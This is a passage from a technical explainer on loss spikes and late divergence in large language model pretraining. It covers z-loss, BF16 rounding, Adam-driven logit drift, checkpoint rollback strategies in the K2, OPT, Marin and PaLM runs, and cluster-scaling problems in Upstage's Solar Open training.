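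The best-known success of clipping is Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot claimed in its 2025 report that the whole pretraining run had no loss spikes. This is encouraging, but one run cannot show that clipping was the reason, especially since Moonshot also used an optimizer other than AdamW for most of the model.

### Growing output logits

The logits at the end of the model can grow too. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

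$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Google's developers met this instability while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and added a penalty known as z-loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \alpha\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-4}$$

The penalty keeps $\log Z$ near zero. It adds 0.01 to the loss at $\log Z = 10$ but 1 at $\log Z = \pm 100$, which is a lot for a model whose loss is around 2.

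Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced the problem in a model with 2.4 million parameters, whose logits became very negative towards the end of training. Without weight decay, it appeared at every model size they tried. Z-loss fixed it, and weight decay also helped in the larger models.

It is odd that this should matter, because adding the same number $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

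$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

The gradient flowing back into the rest of the model also stays the same. In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, all the logits could therefore drift together forever without affecting training.

### How rounding turns drift into divergence

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues argue in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) that the drift does harm because computers round off numbers. They studied what they call "time-bomb spikes". These are actually late divergences, in which the loss falls normally for most of the run, then rises and never recovers.

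They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens each, about twelve times what is usually considered compute-optimal for that size. They tried seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. All runs normalized queries and keys, so attention scores could not be the cause of any divergence. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training, until the loss of the higher-rate run began to climb steadily while its logits grew faster and faster.

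The drift comes from Adam. The output layer has a row of parameters for each token in the vocabulary. For one position in the text, the gradient of row $i$ is

$$g_i = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $h$ is the last layer's output and $y_i$ is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for the others. The $p_i$ and the $y_i$ each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary. An optimizer that multiplies them all by the same number leaves the average row where it was. Adam divides each by its own $\sqrt{v}$, which varies widely between common and rare tokens. Take three rows with gradients of 2, $-1$ and $-1$ and values of $\sqrt{v}$ of 2, 1 and 0.5. Dividing gives 1, $-1$ and $-2$, which sum to $-2$, so the average row moves. Over hundreds of thousands of steps, such movements can add up.

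Rounding makes the drift harmful. BF16 (bfloat16) has 16 bits and uses 8 for the exponent and one for the sign, which leaves 7 for the digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are $1/64$ apart between 2 and 4, but 1 apart between 128 and 256. Logits of 2.3 and 2.6 keep almost exactly the same difference after rounding, so the second token is about 1.35 times as likely as the first. If both logits drift up by 200, they round to 202 and 203, and the second token becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

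To test this, Chen and colleagues trained smaller models, with 28 million parameters, on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. Runs with that layer entirely in BF16 failed first. Runs with the usual mix of 32-bit parameters and BF16 multiplication failed later. Runs with a fully 32-bit output layer stayed stable with all five random seeds, even though their logits grew too. The researchers also recomputed the logits in 32 bits from the same inputs and found that the rounding error had grown by orders of magnitude before each failure.

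This is strong evidence that precision caused the failure, because changing it alone determined whether the model failed. A 32-bit output layer fixes the problem, but GPUs multiply 32-bit numbers much more slowly than 16-bit ones, and the logits take up twice as much memory.

An option that needs fewer resources is to use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum for the output layer only. SGD follows a running average of the gradient without dividing by $\sqrt{v}$, so the average row doesn't move. In the 404-million-parameter runs, it kept the logits nearly under control and reached a competitive loss. Raising AdamW's $\beta_1$ to 0.99 in that layer, so that it averages gradients over more steps, closed much of the gap in loss. But every AdamW version in this comparison failed at the highest learning rate, even with z-loss added, while the SGD version did not.

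Z-loss and μ-centering, which subtracts the average row after each step, also prevented late divergence in the 28-million-parameter models. Both kept the rounding error small. Chen and colleagues infer that all these remedies work for the same reason, but reducing rounding error may not be their only effect.

A normal run would probably be less likely to fail than the runs in these experiments. The 28-million-parameter models in the precision test had a peak learning rate of 0.1, and none of the models used weight decay, although weight decay delays the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to larger models under ordinary conditions. They also report that the open Marin project got substantially worse results when it removed z-loss from a recent training recipe, so z-loss seems useful outside deliberately unstable tests.

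### What BF16 solved and what it left

The older format FP16 loses very small gradients, so it needs dynamic loss scaling. In PyTorch, the scale starts at 65,536. Whenever a gradient exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504 or becomes "not a number", PyTorch skips the update and halves the scale. After 2,000 steps without an overflow, it doubles the scale.

A gradient of $10^{-9}$ is too small for FP16, but multiplying it by a loss scale of 65,536 gives about 0.000066, which fits. Each overflow halves the scale. After twelve halvings the scale is 16, and the scaled gradient rounds to zero. The scale doubles only after 2,000 steps without an overflow, so recovering from twelve halvings takes 24,000 such steps. If an overflow occurs every thousand steps, the scale never doubles and keeps falling. More and more gradients then round to zero, and the loss slowly diverges.

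Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues report that all of BigScience's FP16 runs for BLOOM diverged, and that training was stable only after the team switched to BF16. They add that BF16 could have eased many of Meta's difficulties with OPT-175B. Meta would not have needed better hardware, since its A100 GPUs already supported BF16.

BF16 has a wider range than FP16, which makes loss scaling unnecessary, but it has only 7 mantissa bits to FP16's 10, so its rounding is eight times as coarse. Chen and colleagues cite another 2026 study that traces a different late instability to BF16 rounding in the backward pass through attention. Switching from FP16 to BF16 therefore removes one known cause of divergence but increases the risk of others.

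Narrower number formats leave even less room for large values. When Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues simulated 8-bit training of a mid-sized image-and-caption model, it diverged, and neither gradient clipping nor normalizing the queries and keys prevented this. The only remedy that worked was multiplying each layer's contribution by a learned factor that starts at zero, which kept the values inside the model small.

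### The scale of embeddings and layers

*Spike No More* (2023) looks for the cause of loss spikes in how the model is set up before training. A transformer starts with an embedding, a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to that list. The paper derives an upper bound on the gradients and concludes that training is stable if the layers' outputs are small and the embeddings are large, with a standard deviation close to 1.

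The embeddings matter because most transformers normalize the input to each layer by dividing it by its standard deviation, which also divides the gradient flowing back. If the embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.02, the first normalization makes the gradient 50 times as large. Multiplying the embeddings by a constant or normalizing them directly avoids this. In the paper's experiments, models that met both conditions had no spikes and tolerated higher learning rates.

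Some models normalize without learned gains, the factors by which a layer can rescale each normalized number, and this also seems to affect stability. In one such model with 162 million parameters, Chen and colleagues saw fast spikes that recovered. Adding the gains greatly reduced these spikes in all five pairs of otherwise identical runs, although the late divergences could still occur. An architecture that resists one kind of instability can therefore still be prone to another.

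### What is still disputed about the largest runs

*Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) describes the causes of loss spikes as "still under intense discussion", and *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) still calls them mysterious.

Part of the dispute is over how much the data contributes to spikes. *Simulating Training Spikes* compares runs that read the same text in the same order but start from different random parameters. Small fluctuations in loss line up across the runs, as expected if harder batches give a higher loss, but spikes can come at different steps. A batch that causes a spike in one run may therefore not cause one in another. This fits the view in *Every FLOP Counts* that spikes come from particular combinations of data and optimizer state. It rules out bad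 text as a complete explanation, but does not settle whether the mechanisms inside the model or those in Adam are responsible.

It is also unclear why spikes persist late in training. *K2-Horizon* counts a spike whenever the loss is more than five robust standard deviations above its recent level. In K2-V2, an earlier model, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the comparable 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, only 52% did, so spikes were not much rarer later on. The learning rate usually falls late in a run, which raises the limit of $2/\eta$ and alone should make spikes less common. But $v$ can also fall, and Bai and colleagues prove for their one-parameter case that a declining learning rate does not prevent the instability if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1. It is unknown whether this happens at the lower $\beta_2$ used in most large runs.

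The K2 Team also found that the gradient norm gives little warning of a spike. This is evidence against explanations in which gradients throughout the model grow sharply well before the loss does. It is compatible with a problem that starts in one layer, where even a large change in the gradient can barely affect the total norm, and with gradients that become more similar without becoming larger.

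To tell these apart in a large run, a team would have to record $R$ for each layer, the largest attention score and $\log Z$ in the steps before each spike. All three take little compute compared with measuring curvature. The K2 Team has released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders could try to replay the steps before a spike and take these measurements, if the checkpoints include Adam's running averages and the spike recurs.

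## Deciding what to do when the loss goes wrong

When the loss jumps, engineers rarely know which mechanism is at work, and they usually lack the measurements that could tell them. They have to act anyway, because the whole cluster is either training a damaged model or standing idle. The published runs show much the same set of choices:

| Response | What it costs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing, if the loss recovers | All work after the jump may be lost |
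| Restart from the latest checkpoint | The restart and the steps since the last save | The same spike comes back |
| Roll back further | Hundreds or thousands of steps | Another spike a little later |
| Skip the data around the spike | Some unused text, usually plus a rollback | The data was not the cause |
| Lower the learning rate | Slower learning | Learning stalls |
| Tighten gradient clipping | Almost no compute | Large but useful gradients count for less |
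| Change the optimizer or the model | Tuning, and often a temporary rise in the loss | The new setup is untested at that size |

Teams often combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one helped.

### Which spikes to leave alone

Waiting briefly is nearly always worth it. Suppose a restart costs $C$ steps of repeated work, and engineers first wait $w$ steps to see whether the loss comes down. If it comes down by itself with probability $p$, waiting is cheaper on average when

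$$(1-p)(w+C) < C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{w}{w+C}$$

With a checkpoint every 250 steps, a restart repeats 125 steps on average. Waiting ten steps before restarting saves steps on average if more than 7% of such spikes recover in that time. For a wait of 433 steps, the threshold rises to 78%. The calculation ignores the time a restart takes, which would favour waiting, and any lasting damage from the spike, which would favour restarting.

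The K2 Team wrote a program to handle this trade-off for a 70-billion-parameter model (*K2-V2*, 2025). It restarts the job only if the lowest loss in a window of recent steps is above one threshold and the highest is above another. A jump that recovers within the window doesn't trigger a restart because the lowest loss is below the first threshold. A loss that is slightly high but level doesn't trigger one either, because the highest loss is below the second. The team leaves narrow spikes alone and rolls back wide ones, because wide spikes sometimes hurt test scores later.

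The team's largest model in *K2-Horizon*, with 375 billion parameters, had a monitor of the same design. Every 30 minutes, the monitor checked the last 35 minutes of training loss. If ten steps in a row were above 0.97 and at least one of them was above 1.2, it stopped the job and resumed from the last checkpoint before the first of those steps, because any newer checkpoint could already contain the damage. If five steps in a row were above 0.95 and at least one was above 0.99, it only sent a notification.

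These thresholds suit the first of the model's two pretraining phases, which ended with an average loss of 0.88. The second phase used a different data mix, and its loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps and was still 0.98 at the end. With the same thresholds, ordinary steps would have met the first condition for much of that phase, and a single noisy step above 1.2 could have triggered a restart. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the thresholds need retuning when the loss range shifts, and the program cannot do this itself.

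To count spikes, the K2 Team uses a measure that adapts to the recent loss. If $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, $m_t$ its median over a trailing window of 1% of the run, and $\text{MAD}_t$ the median distance of the losses in that window from the rolling median, then

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A spike episode begins when $z$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z$ has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, which gave a $z$ of about 15. One unit of $z$ therefore corresponded to a change in loss of about 0.012, so an episode would have begun at a loss of about 0.95.

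That is far below the 1.2 that triggers an automatic restart. In the first phase, half of the episodes that remain in the final model's history lasted four steps or fewer, and the median peak was a $z$ of about 17, or a loss of roughly 1.1. Most of these episodes would not have triggered a restart.

The K2 Team also found that the gradient norm gives little warning of a spike. After controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the last ten steps multiplied the odds that a spike would begin by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Rises 11 to 100 steps beforehand had no measurable effect. The team thinks even the rise in the last ten steps may be part of the spike itself.

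This would be nearly useless as an alarm. On the path that led to the final model, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps in the first phase. A rise of two standard deviations would increase the chance of a spike starting to only about one in 700 per step, so almost every alarm would be false.

Experienced people also disagree about which spikes matter. Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments as they run, trained a 32-billion-parameter model whose loss spiked far more often than its 8-billion-parameter predecessor's. When the team posted the loss curve, some outsiders said the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought it looked acceptable. The team decided spikes were fine as long as the loss quickly returned to its previous course.

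This worked for about 70,000 steps. Then the loss spiked and settled at a slightly higher level than before, as Marin describes in a separate post. The rise was so small in absolute terms that a monitor with thresholds like the K2 Team's would probably have missed it. Marin's engineers noticed because they were comparing the loss level before and after the spike.

### How far to go back

When the loss spiked on its 375-billion-parameter model, the K2 Team normally resumed from the latest checkpoint. It rolled back further 40 times, 29 in the first phase and 11 in the second, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, 2% of the first phase.

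*K2-V2* gives the automatic rule for choosing a checkpoint. If the program saves every $I$ steps and a spike begins at step $t$, the job resumes from

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{I} \right\rfloor \times I$$

In the first phase, a spike began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still too high when the branch ended at step 84,547. With $I = 250$, the rule requires going back only to step 84,000, but the job resumed from step 82,000 and passed the same stretch without trouble.

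The rule failed more obviously near the end of that phase. Around step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The job resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place. Of ten attempts from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. The run got past this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. That replay produced a new checkpoint at step 199,500, and four further attempts from it also passed.

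More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The last came 20 steps after a checkpoint, and the job resumed from that checkpoint more than forty times. It got past the spike only after a rollback to step 200,000, 500 steps before that checkpoint.

Rounding error probably explains why a longer rollback helps. Two replays from the same checkpoint start with identical parameters and optimizer averages and presumably train on the same text, so they differ only in tiny rounding errors that depend on the order in which GPUs add numbers. These differences stay small over 20 or 38 steps, and the spike recurs, but over hundreds or thousands of steps they can grow until the model reaches the same text in a somewhat different state. The later spikes suggest that the rollback avoided one spike but left the model prone to instability.

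*K2-Horizon* attributes the repeated attempts to the monitor, which has no limit on how often it can resume from one checkpoint. This may not be the whole explanation. In the one attempt that the report plots in detail, the loss was still about 0.9 at the start, and the job stopped at step 199,543, only a few steps after the loss rose. That is too soon for the monitor's test, which needs ten high steps in a row. The thresholds may have been different at the time, or a person or another program may have stopped the job.

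The report doesn't say how long the forty attempts took. If the half-hourly monitor had to catch each one, they would have taken about 20 hours.

The K2 Team says it left out a limit on purpose, so that repeated failures at one step would alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. A program could make that decision too, by doubling the distance after each failure. From step 200,500, it would have tried step 200,250 and then step 200,000, where the engineers ended up. Two tries would have been a clear improvement on the more than forty that were made. From step 199,500, the program would have gone back past the engineers' choice of 196,000 on its fifth try. If all the shorter rollbacks had failed, the run would have repeated almost 8,000 steps in total, about twice as many as with the engineers' single jump.

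Engineers can roll back only if the old checkpoints still exist. One checkpoint of this model takes about 5.3 terabytes at the 14 bytes per parameter that Han and colleagues give. Keeping enough checkpoints to go back 4,217 steps, with one saved every 250 steps, takes about 90 terabytes. The K2 Team deletes most older checkpoints and usually keeps one every 5,000 steps, so a problem that engineers discover late can force them to roll back much further than necessary.

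Because of these replays, much of the instability was not part of the final model's training history. In the first phase, 184 of 267 spike episodes (69%) occurred on branches that the team later discarded, compared with 38 of 109 (35%) in the second phase. The first-phase share is high partly because a spike that recurs in every replay is counted each time. If forty of the 184 episodes came from the attempts at step 200,500, excluding them would lower the share to 63%.

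While training OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the dynamic loss scale tended to collapse towards zero and the last layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) grew sharply. They therefore restarted from checkpoints where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the size of the activations would fall instead of growing without limit.

A loss scale below 1 shrinks small gradients instead of enlarging them. The latest checkpoint can be a poor one to restart from because it may have been saved after the scale collapsed, even if its loss looks normal. Most current runs use BF16 and have no loss scale to check, but the size of the activations is still worth recording.

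### Skipping the data

One response to a loss spike is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the data near the spike, which should work if a bad batch was the cause. Google's developers did this for their 2022 model PaLM, according to Chen and colleagues. They also found that the same batches caused no spike when replayed from a different checkpoint, so the batches were not bad in themselves.

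Chen and colleagues tested skipping batches in October 2026 on small models trained at very high learning rates. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent level, measured over 1,000 steps, the program skipped the batch and restored an earlier optimizer state, either the previous one or the one before that. In both versions, more spikes soon followed. The researchers conclude that the batches expose an instability already in the parameters or the optimizer state.

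They also looked at individual predictions during a loss spike. In a model with 162 million parameters, the worst prediction came in a sentence about the commemoration of a war. The correct token after "Command" was "ery", for "Commandery", but the model assigned nearly all the probability to "ible", for a loss of 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7, only a little worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. It would be hard to write a data filter that prevents this kind of failure, because "Command" is an ordinary word.

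Leaving out individual tokens worked better against spikes. In a run with a peak learning rate of 0.15, ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with extreme loss removed the major spikes, but the model learned more slowly and less well overall, presumably because some of the hardest tokens are also useful.

This is good evidence against skipping batches as a cure, but it doesn't fully test what Google did. The learning rate of 0.15 was over a thousand times the peak used for OPT-175B, and the models lacked the learned gains that greatly reduce this kind of spike. The program also restored a very recent optimizer state, whereas PaLM's developers returned to an earlier checkpoint. Judging by the K2 Team's experience, going back further may explain most of PaLM's recovery, and skipping the data may only have made the second attempt different from the first.

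The two smaller K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 billion and 36 billion parameters, trained on the same batches at every step, with the same learning rate and batch size. Counting discarded branches, the 3.7-billion-parameter model had 226 spike episodes and the 36-billion-parameter model had 33. The text alone can't explain this sevenfold difference, but the models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. Comparing the exact steps of the spikes in the published logs would show whether both models spiked on any of the same batches.

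Data can still make a run less stable. Zhang and colleagues left some parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, out of OPT's training data, in some cases because those parts had caused gradient norm spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They excluded whole sources before the main run, which is easier to justify than removing batches after a spike.

A change in the data can also look like instability. Near step 190,000, late in Marin's run, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. A damaged model would have done worse on both, so the team suspected the order of the training data. Its program picked the document for position $x$ with the formula

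$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the number of documents. This visits every document once, but not necessarily in a well-mixed order. If $a$ is 3, for example, the first thousand picks all come from within the same three thousand neighbouring documents. A better shuffle removed the shift.

By then, the Marin team had also found questions from a mathematics test in the training data for this last stage, so they discarded the stage and repeated it from step 160,000. The repeat used about 1.07 trillion tokens, compared with about 0.02 trillion for all the short runs in which they had tried to fix the loss spikes.

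### Taking smaller steps

Whenever the loss diverged during the training of OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues' main remedy was to lower the learning rate and resume from an earlier checkpoint. Their planned smooth schedule therefore ended up with several abrupt changes, each of which clearly affected the loss on held-out text.

The original learning rate may have been too high. Across the OPT models, the peak rate falls from 0.0006 for the smallest to 0.00008 for OPT-66B, then rises to 0.00012 for OPT-175B. The last two used the same batch size, so it doesn't explain the increase. The OPT paper reports no test of a lower starting rate at full size, which would have required a second run.

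It is also unclear how much the cuts contributed, because the team always combined them with a rollback. The K2 Team's rollbacks often got past a spike without any reported change to the learning rate. Cutting the rate should do more to prevent the next spike, and *K2-Horizon* contains some evidence for this. The five larger models held their peak rate throughout pretraining, and between 43% and 67% of their spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The 0.9-billion-parameter model's rate declined from early on, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40%.

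The K2 Team suspects that the constant rate explains why spikes continued so late in the larger models. This explanation is simpler than a late fall in Adam's averages, although the smallest model also differed from them in size, vocabulary and amount of data.

Mid-training gives weaker support than it seems to. The 375-billion-parameter model spent most of that stage at a lower learning rate, and the K2 Team calls the interruptions in it far milder. The rollbacks were shorter, but they occurred 5.3 times per 100,000 steps, compared with 13.8 in the first phase of pretraining and 4.6 in the second. The mid-training figure is based on only three rollbacks in 57,000 steps, so it could easily have been half or double that by chance.

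A lower learning rate slows learning, and it also changes the effect of weight decay. In PyTorch's form of AdamW, the decay shrinks each parameter by $\eta\lambda$ per step, so the influence of old parameter values fades over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. As a share of a run of $T$ steps, this is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}$$

For K2-V2, with a peak learning rate of 0.00015, a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.05 and 1.25 million steps, $\tau$ is about 0.107. Halving the learning rate without changing $\lambda$ doubles $\tau$. The K2 Team found in small models that a badly chosen $\tau$ makes spikes more frequent, so an engineer who cuts the learning rate in an emergency may be changing two things that affect stability, the learning rate and $\tau$.

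The learning rate can also become too low to be useful. When K2-V2's rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1% of its peak, the overall size of the parameters stopped changing. The team took this as a sign that learning had stalled, possibly because 16-bit numbers were too coarse for such small updates. They kept the rate at that level for the rest of pretraining.

Tighter clipping is a milder measure because it affects only steps with unusually large gradients. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 helped with stability early in OPT-175B's run. A sensible threshold depends on the model's typical gradient norm. Marin's was about 0.2, so the usual threshold of 1.0 let through gradients five times the normal size. The team lowered the threshold to 0.2 at around step 56,400, but the spikes continued.

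Marin then tried limiting the updates that AdamW computes from the gradients, because the updates always jumped in size before the gradient norm did. From about step 72,200, Marin clipped any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. On the advice of a researcher outside the team, it later skipped those steps entirely. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that "Nothing helped," but according to Marin's own retrospective, these measures softened the spikes without removing them.

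The test of update clipping was imperfect because the team accidentally switched it off for a few thousand steps between about 74,000 and 80,000, just before the run became much worse. The team says this may have contributed. But by step 80,000, spikes were occurring even with all the clipping in place.

### Changing the optimizer or the model

Changing the optimizer during a run has a poor record. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing AdamW with plain SGD on OPT-175B, but progress soon levelled off and they went back to AdamW. Resetting the loss scale fixed some divergences but not all. Switching to a newer version of the Megatron library worked better, since it kept the activations smaller and made training faster. A team could easily overlook a software update as a remedy for a diverging loss.

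Marin's engineers made two attempts of this kind from their checkpoint at step 80,000. They first rebuilt the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint, including the history of update sizes that the clipping needed. This calmed the gradients for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. They then switched to Muon, a newer optimizer that other teams had used successfully, with a learning rate of 0.002 and the old schedule. The loss looked good at first, but it still spiked, a little later than with AdamW, and eventually kept rising. The team thinks Muon needed more tuning than they had time for, so the failure is weak evidence against Muon.

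A change to the model worked. The team added normalization of queries and keys to the attention layers, kept the other parameters and the optimizer state from step 80,000, and raised the learning rate again from a low value over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first because the parameters had adapted to attention without normalization. It recovered within about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to the earlier post. Either way, recovery took only 200 to 300 steps. The spikes did not return in the remaining 80,000 steps of that stage.

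Part of the quick recovery may come from the low learning rate, because the loss often falls temporarily when the rate does. The earlier post mentions such a drop, after which the loss settled slightly below its old course. The absence of spikes over 80,000 steps is harder to explain this way. Marin did not run a control from the same checkpoint with only the new warmup, but rebuilding the optimizer state failed, so a fresh start for the optimizer would probably not have been enough.

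This is the best public evidence that a team can repair a large model's architecture halfway through pretraining without starting over. But it is only one case, and the change was well suited to being made mid-run. Normalization rescales numbers the model already computes, so most of what the model has learned remains usable. Changing the number of layers or the vocabulary would disrupt far more of what it has learned.

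### Which decisions became rules

The four runs differ mainly in what the teams left to software:

| Run | What the software handled | What engineers decided |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Loss scaling, gradient clipping | Restart point, learning rate, clipping threshold, optimizer, library version |
| K2-V2, 70 billion parameters | Detecting wide spikes and resuming before them | Thresholds, lowest learning rate |
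| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | The same | Thresholds, longer rollbacks |
| Marin, 32 billion parameters | Clipping gradients and updates, skipping outlier steps | Which spikes to accept, when to add each safeguard, the change to attention |

Between OPT-175B and the K2 models, the routine part of the work was automated. A program can detect a lasting rise in the loss and return to the checkpoint before it using two thresholds and a division. A mistake in these decisions also does little harm, since an unnecessary restart repeats at most 250 steps.

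The decisions left to engineers involve more lost work or more uncertainty. Some look easy to automate, such as going back further after repeated failures or comparing training loss with the loss on held-out text. It is much harder to write a rule for deciding that a run needs a different attention mechanism, because the same symptoms might have come from the learning rate, the number format or the data.

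Despite their experience, these engineers worked by something close to trial and error. Zhang and colleagues tried SGD without success, the K2 Team let one checkpoint fail more than forty times, and Marin tried five remedies before finding the one that worked. They had saved checkpoints to return to and enough measurements to tell whether a change had helped. A new team could work the same way, and the trials need not use much compute. Marin's failed rescue attempts after step 80,000 used about 0.3% as many tokens as the final model's training.

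Reading may not be enough to know which remedy to try. Marin's team knew that other groups recommended normalizing queries and keys, but had left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it.

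## What small tests do not show

A full rehearsal of a pretraining run would take as much computing as the run itself, so teams test with smaller models, fewer machines and less text. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage tested designs for Solar Open on a similar model a tenth of the size, trained on 50 to 100 billion tokens. Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. It therefore uses only 12 billion of its 102 billion parameters for any one token. Training the smaller model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1/2,400 of the arithmetic of the full run, which covered 19.7 trillion tokens.

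These tests caught a problem with routing. Routers tend to overload some experts and underuse others, and one common correction balanced the load in the later layers of the test model but not in the early ones. Upstage fixed this before the main run by adding a penalty for uneven routing.

A test on a few machines can't reveal a fault that only occurs on many machines. The engineering conference @Scale lists a talk on OPT-175B whose topics include hardware failures, numerical instability, and the limits of transferring small-scale results. People who have worked on a large run should have their biggest advantage with the problems that small tests miss.

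### Throughput on 16 and 60 nodes

When Upstage went from 16 nodes to 60, its throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 "TPS", which must mean tokens per second per GPU. A cluster that processed 5,400 tokens per second in total would take 116 years to process 19.7 trillion tokens. At 5,400 tokens per second per GPU, 480 GPUs would take 88 days, which fits the three months Upstage had planned.

With 3.75 times as many GPUs, the cluster processed text only 2.9 times as fast. The lost throughput was equivalent to switching off 108 of the 480 GPUs and would have stretched the run to 111 days.

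Upstage had sharded the model across all the GPUs, so each GPU had to collect slices from all the others before it could compute a layer. If the slices travel around a ring of $K$ GPUs, this takes about

$$t = (K-1)\,\alpha + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{M}{b}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fixed delay of one hand-off, $M$ the size of the layer and $b$ the bandwidth. Going from 128 to 480 GPUs hardly changes the second term, but it makes the first almost four times as large. On two nodes, with 16 GPUs, there would be only 15 hand-offs, and the delay could easily go unnoticed.

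Upstage responded by splitting the cluster into six groups of ten nodes. Each group shards a complete copy of the model across its own GPUs and averages its gradients with the other groups. This raised throughput to 5,400. Each GPU must store a slice six times as large, but at Foreman's 16 bytes per parameter that is about 21 gigabytes instead of 3.4, which fits easily on a GPU with 192 gigabytes. Upstage credits the faster links inside each node for the gain, but a group of ten nodes still sends much of its traffic between nodes. Fewer hand-offs or shorter routes through the network seem more likely explanations.

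Most of Upstage's other speedups did not depend on cluster size. For example, the router switched to 32-bit numbers for one calculation and never switched back, so the operations that followed also ran in 32 bits. Fixing this made training 13.7% faster. Skipping some unnecessary padding gained another 14.5%. A careful test on a single node could have found both problems.

The percentages Upstage lists imply that regrouping the nodes made training 1.27 times as fast and that the other fixes together made it 1.58 times as fast. Combined, these gains would double the speed, but Upstage's running totals rise only from 4,000 to 7,200, a factor of 1.8. By either calculation, small tests could have revealed more of the lost speed than the 60-node runs did.

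### Eight hours to load the data

The 60-node job also took over 8 hours to start, because each worker process loaded the whole dataset before picking out its own share. Lablup reports that earlier tests on 2 to 4 nodes showed no major problem.

Five organizations ran the cluster together. Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom operated the cloud service, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, Nvidia supplied the hardware, and VAST Data supplied the storage. None of them could explain from its own measurements why training started late. The training program's logs recorded only the delay, and the storage measurements didn't show which kind of request was responsible. Each node was receiving 4 to 10 gibibytes per second, which looked normal.

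The teams found the cause by putting the measurements from all layers on one timeline. The program was meant to read large files from start to finish, but the storage system was receiving so many small reads at scattered positions that they overloaded its metadata service, which tracks where files are. The nodes were probably also reading the same data repeatedly, because even 4 gibibytes per second on each of 60 nodes would add up to over 7 petabytes in eight hours, more than three times what the storage system can hold.

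Overload of this kind gives little warning. In the simplest model of a queue, a request that takes time $S$ on an idle system takes

$$T = \frac{S}{1-\rho}$$

when the system is busy for a fraction $\rho$ of the time. Suppose each node used 1.6% of the metadata service's capacity. Four nodes would then slow requests by 7%, which nobody would notice, but 60 nodes would make them take 25 times as long.

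Upstage changed the program so that each worker opens only the files it needs. VAST's storage also began deleting files in the background and changed how far it reads ahead. After these changes, startup took about 8 minutes. Neither company says how much each change contributed. Without a fix, the job would have lost about 9% of its time to restarts at Lablup's failure rate, or 72% at Llama 3's.

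Lablup's conclusions that small tests can't predict such problems and that no single team could have found this one both seem too strong. It took five organizations because each held only part of the evidence, and a company that ran its own machines and storage might have found it alone. A small test might also have found it if engineers had started 480 reading processes on four nodes, without any model, and watched what happened to the storage. But they would have had to suspect the storage first, and having seen such a fault before would have helped them do so. A newcomer team that rents its cluster might not even have access to the storage measurements.

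### Power and heat

A large training run can strain the power grid. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how tens of thousands of GPUs can raise or lower their power use at the same time, for instance when they all wait for a checkpoint. Power use across the data centre can then change by tens of megawatts at once.

The 128 GPUs in a 16-node test draw up to 700 watts each, so their total power consumption can change by at most 90 kilowatts. For the 16,384 GPUs of the Llama 3 run, the change could be at most 11.5 megawatts, so Meta's figure must include other equipment or refer to larger jobs. The operator can handle these swings for a team that rents a small part of a data centre, but a team that fills a building has to manage them itself.

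Meta also found that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because GPUs adjust their clock speeds in the midday heat. Any short test would miss this, no matter how many machines it used. The variation is small, but engineers who measure the old code at midnight and the new code at noon may reject a change that made training 1% faster.

### From small models to large ones

Teams also have to use small tests to choose settings such as the learning rate, because no team can afford to try several values at full size. But larger models generally need lower learning rates than small ones.

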